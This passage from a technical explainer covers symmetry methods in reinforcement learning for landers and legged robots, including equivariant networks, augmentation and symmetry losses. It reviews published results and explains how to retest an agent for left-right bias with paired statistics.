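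$$\text{left} = f(s), \qquad \text{right} = f(\bar s), \qquad \text{main} = h(s) + h(\bar s).$$

Reflecting the state exchanges $s$ and $\bar s$, so the left and right scores swap and the main engine's score stays the same. A third network can score "do nothing" the same way the main engine is scored.

Hakoda and colleagues apply this idea to robots by learning a policy for the left half of the body and reusing it, mirrored, for the right. They also changed PPO's limit on updates to apply to the product of the two halves' probability ratios. Earlier versions treated the halves as two agents and limited each ratio separately. If both ratios are 1.15, each is below the usual limit of 1.2, but the probability of the whole body's action has changed by a factor of 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32. They report that their method beat earlier approaches on most of ten symmetric tasks and at least matched plain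 PPO on six asymmetric ones.

The code around an equivariant network can still break the symmetry. Many programs subtract the average of past observations from each input. If the lander has spent more time on the right and its average position is 0.1, positions of 0.2 and −0.2 become 0.1 and −0.3, which are no longer mirror images. Abdolhosseini and colleagues recommend calculating these averages from the recorded states and their reflections together. Exploration noise can also be lopsided if training learns a separate amount for each motor. In neutral states, a deterministic equivariant policy needs something outside the policy to break the tie between left and right.

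The evidence on performance is mixed. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* tested a four-legged robot that stands up and pushes doors open with its front legs. Some policies trained on both left-handed and right-handed doors, and others on only one kind. The asymmetry index is 0 if the robot succeeds equally often with both kinds of door and 200 if it succeeds with only one.

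| Doors in training | Method | Success rate | Asymmetry index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds | Plain PPO | 61% ± 8 | 12.3 |
| Both kinds | Augmentation | 50% ± 37 | 3.8 |
| Both kinds | Equivariant network | 60% ± 17 | 1.7 |
| One kind | Plain PPO | 43% ± 2 | 200.0 |
| One kind | Augmentation | 54% ± 33 | 3.0 |
| One kind | Equivariant network | 66% ± 23 | 1.0 |

Both corrections made the robot's performance more symmetric and let it succeed on doors it had not trained on. But when training included both kinds of door, neither correction raised the average success rate. Results also varied very widely between the three seeds. With augmentation and both kinds of door, the published mean, maximum and spread imply that one seed succeeded only about 8% of the time. A policy can get an excellent asymmetry index by failing equally often on both sides.

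The paper suggests that training on one kind of door worked better because the simulator randomly varied the joints and so was not perfectly symmetric. With three seeds and spreads this wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

On a physical robot, the equivariant policy opened both left- and right-handed doors after training only on right-handed ones, while the augmented policy tended to rely on one front leg. In a second physical test, in which the robot turned while standing on two legs, the augmented policy was more robust and succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The paper's explanation is that augmentation lets a policy adapt to small asymmetries in the robot, which a strictly equivariant network cannot do.

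A later comparison used more seeds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*, trained a four-legged robot to follow a figure of eight, which requires equal skill at left and right turns. Only two of five seeds with a standard equivariant network passed a basic walking test, compared with all five for plain PPO and for augmentation. The researchers' own network, which combines the mirror map with a graph of how the joints connect, also passed with all five and had the smallest errors:

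| Method | Speed error (m/s) | Turning error (rad/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 0.084 | 0.150 |
| Augmentation | 0.077 | 0.146 |
| Standard equivariant network (two seeds) | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Equivariant graph network | 0.061 | 0.101 |

In simulation, the new network's errors were 21% and 22% below the best competing result. On the physical robot, the advantage shrank to 3% and 10%.

The same experiments included a network with the wrong symmetry, which treated the legs as interchangeable but left out the sign changes that a reflection requires. Its speed error was 0.089 on its own and 0.293 with correctly mirrored data, probably because the network could not fit that data. The mirror map therefore needs checking before it is built into a network or a data pipeline.

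For a simulated lander, augmentation is a sensible first choice because it needs few code changes and enforces a wrong mirror map less rigidly than an equivariant network would. An equivariant network is more attractive when even a small remaining bias would matter and the environment has passed its mirror tests.

### When the symmetry is imperfect

Abreu and colleagues designed their method for robots whose two sides differ slightly. It is a form of symmetry loss with several safeguards.

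The first controls which side changes. For each state the agent visits, the method adjusts the policy's action only in the mirrored state, so most adjustments copy skill from the side with more practice to the side with less. If 80% of a robot's turns in a maze are to the left, 80% of the adjustments copy left-turning skill to the right, and 20% go the other way.

A second safeguard, the value gate, blocks an adjustment when the mirrored state has a much higher estimated value than the visited state. With the recommended factor of 1.5, if the visited state has a value of 100, the gate blocks any change to the action in a mirrored state with a value above 150. The method also skips states close to neutral ones, where the policy may need to break the symmetry, and limits how far each update can move an action.

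Finally, the method learns corrections to the mirror map. If the left motor is 80% as strong as the right, it needs 1.25 times the command to produce the same movement. The method estimates these factors by comparing the policy's actions in mirrored states, and updates them slowly to reduce noise.

In a symmetric simulator, this last step risks letting the learned map absorb the bias instead of removing it, because a policy that habitually pushes harder on the left looks just like one compensating for a weak left motor. Keeping the map fixed is safer when the environment has passed its mirror tests.

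In a test with a symmetric four-legged robot that had to walk in eight directions, plain PPO reached an average return of 892 and the new method 2,183. An improved symmetry loss reached 2,082, so most of the gain came from using symmetry at all. The new method's lead was larger when training covered only two of the eight directions. It then scored 2,580 across all eight, compared with 2,040 for the researchers' earlier method and 824 for plain PPO. Each figure is an average over 12 policies. The researchers tuned the symmetry methods for each scenario but kept PPO's settings fixed, which probably exaggerates the advantage over plain PPO. They report that the new method also matched or beat the alternatives in most tests with unequal motors, unequal feet or tilted ground.

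### Testing the corrected agent

The retest should use the same measures that revealed the bias, on mirrored pairs with new environment seeds. Reusing the old episodes would favour a correction tuned until those episodes looked balanced.

At least one test should measure something the correction did not directly target. A symmetry loss reduces the mirror discrepancy by design, so a low discrepancy is weak evidence that the behaviour has changed. The humanoid that Nie and colleagues trained with such a loss still drifted left. With an equivariant network, the discrepancy should be zero apart from rounding, and a larger value means the code has a mistake.

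The tester should report the return from each side as well as the gap, since a gap can close in more than one way. Suppose the original lander scored 290 from the left and 150 from the right:

| After the correction | Left | Right | Gap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lander A | 285 | 283 | 2 | The weak side improved |
| Lander B | 220 | 220 | 0 | The sides met in the middle |
| Lander C | 152 | 150 | 2 | The strong side got worse |

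Only Lander A is a clear success, although Lander B has the smallest gap.

A test that finds no significant bias does not prove that the bias is gone, because the test may have been too small. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the paired differences in return have a standard deviation of 60 points, 500 pairs give a margin of about 5.3 points. An estimated gap of 2 points then has an interval from −3.3 to 7.3. This interval lies within a limit of 10 points but not a limit of 5, which would take roughly 1,500 pairs.

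These checks apply to only one agent. To support a claim about the training recipe, the tester needs to train agents from several new seeds, with and without the correction. If some of the recipe's agents lean left and others lean right, the tester should compare the spread of their biases rather than the average. The first 12 landers described earlier had a standard deviation of 15 points. If 12 corrected landers had a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio of the variances would be 9. If the biases are roughly normally distributed, chance alone would produce a ratio above 3.5 in only about one in 40 comparisons.

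The retest should also include episodes that start in or near neutral states, where a corrected walker may hop and a corrected robot may stall in front of an obstacle.

If the agent controls a real machine, the mirrored tests have to be repeated there, with enough trials to be informative.

Ten trials per side are too few to detect any but the largest gaps in success rate. Nine successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%.

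Real machines are never perfectly symmetric, and the mirrored wrapper can help separate the robot's bias from the policy's. For example, if a robot passes obstacles on the left 58% of the time both with and without the wrapper, the test shows no sign of bias in the policy. The tester should then look for a weak motor or a badly calibrated sensor, because making the policy more symmetric would not help.
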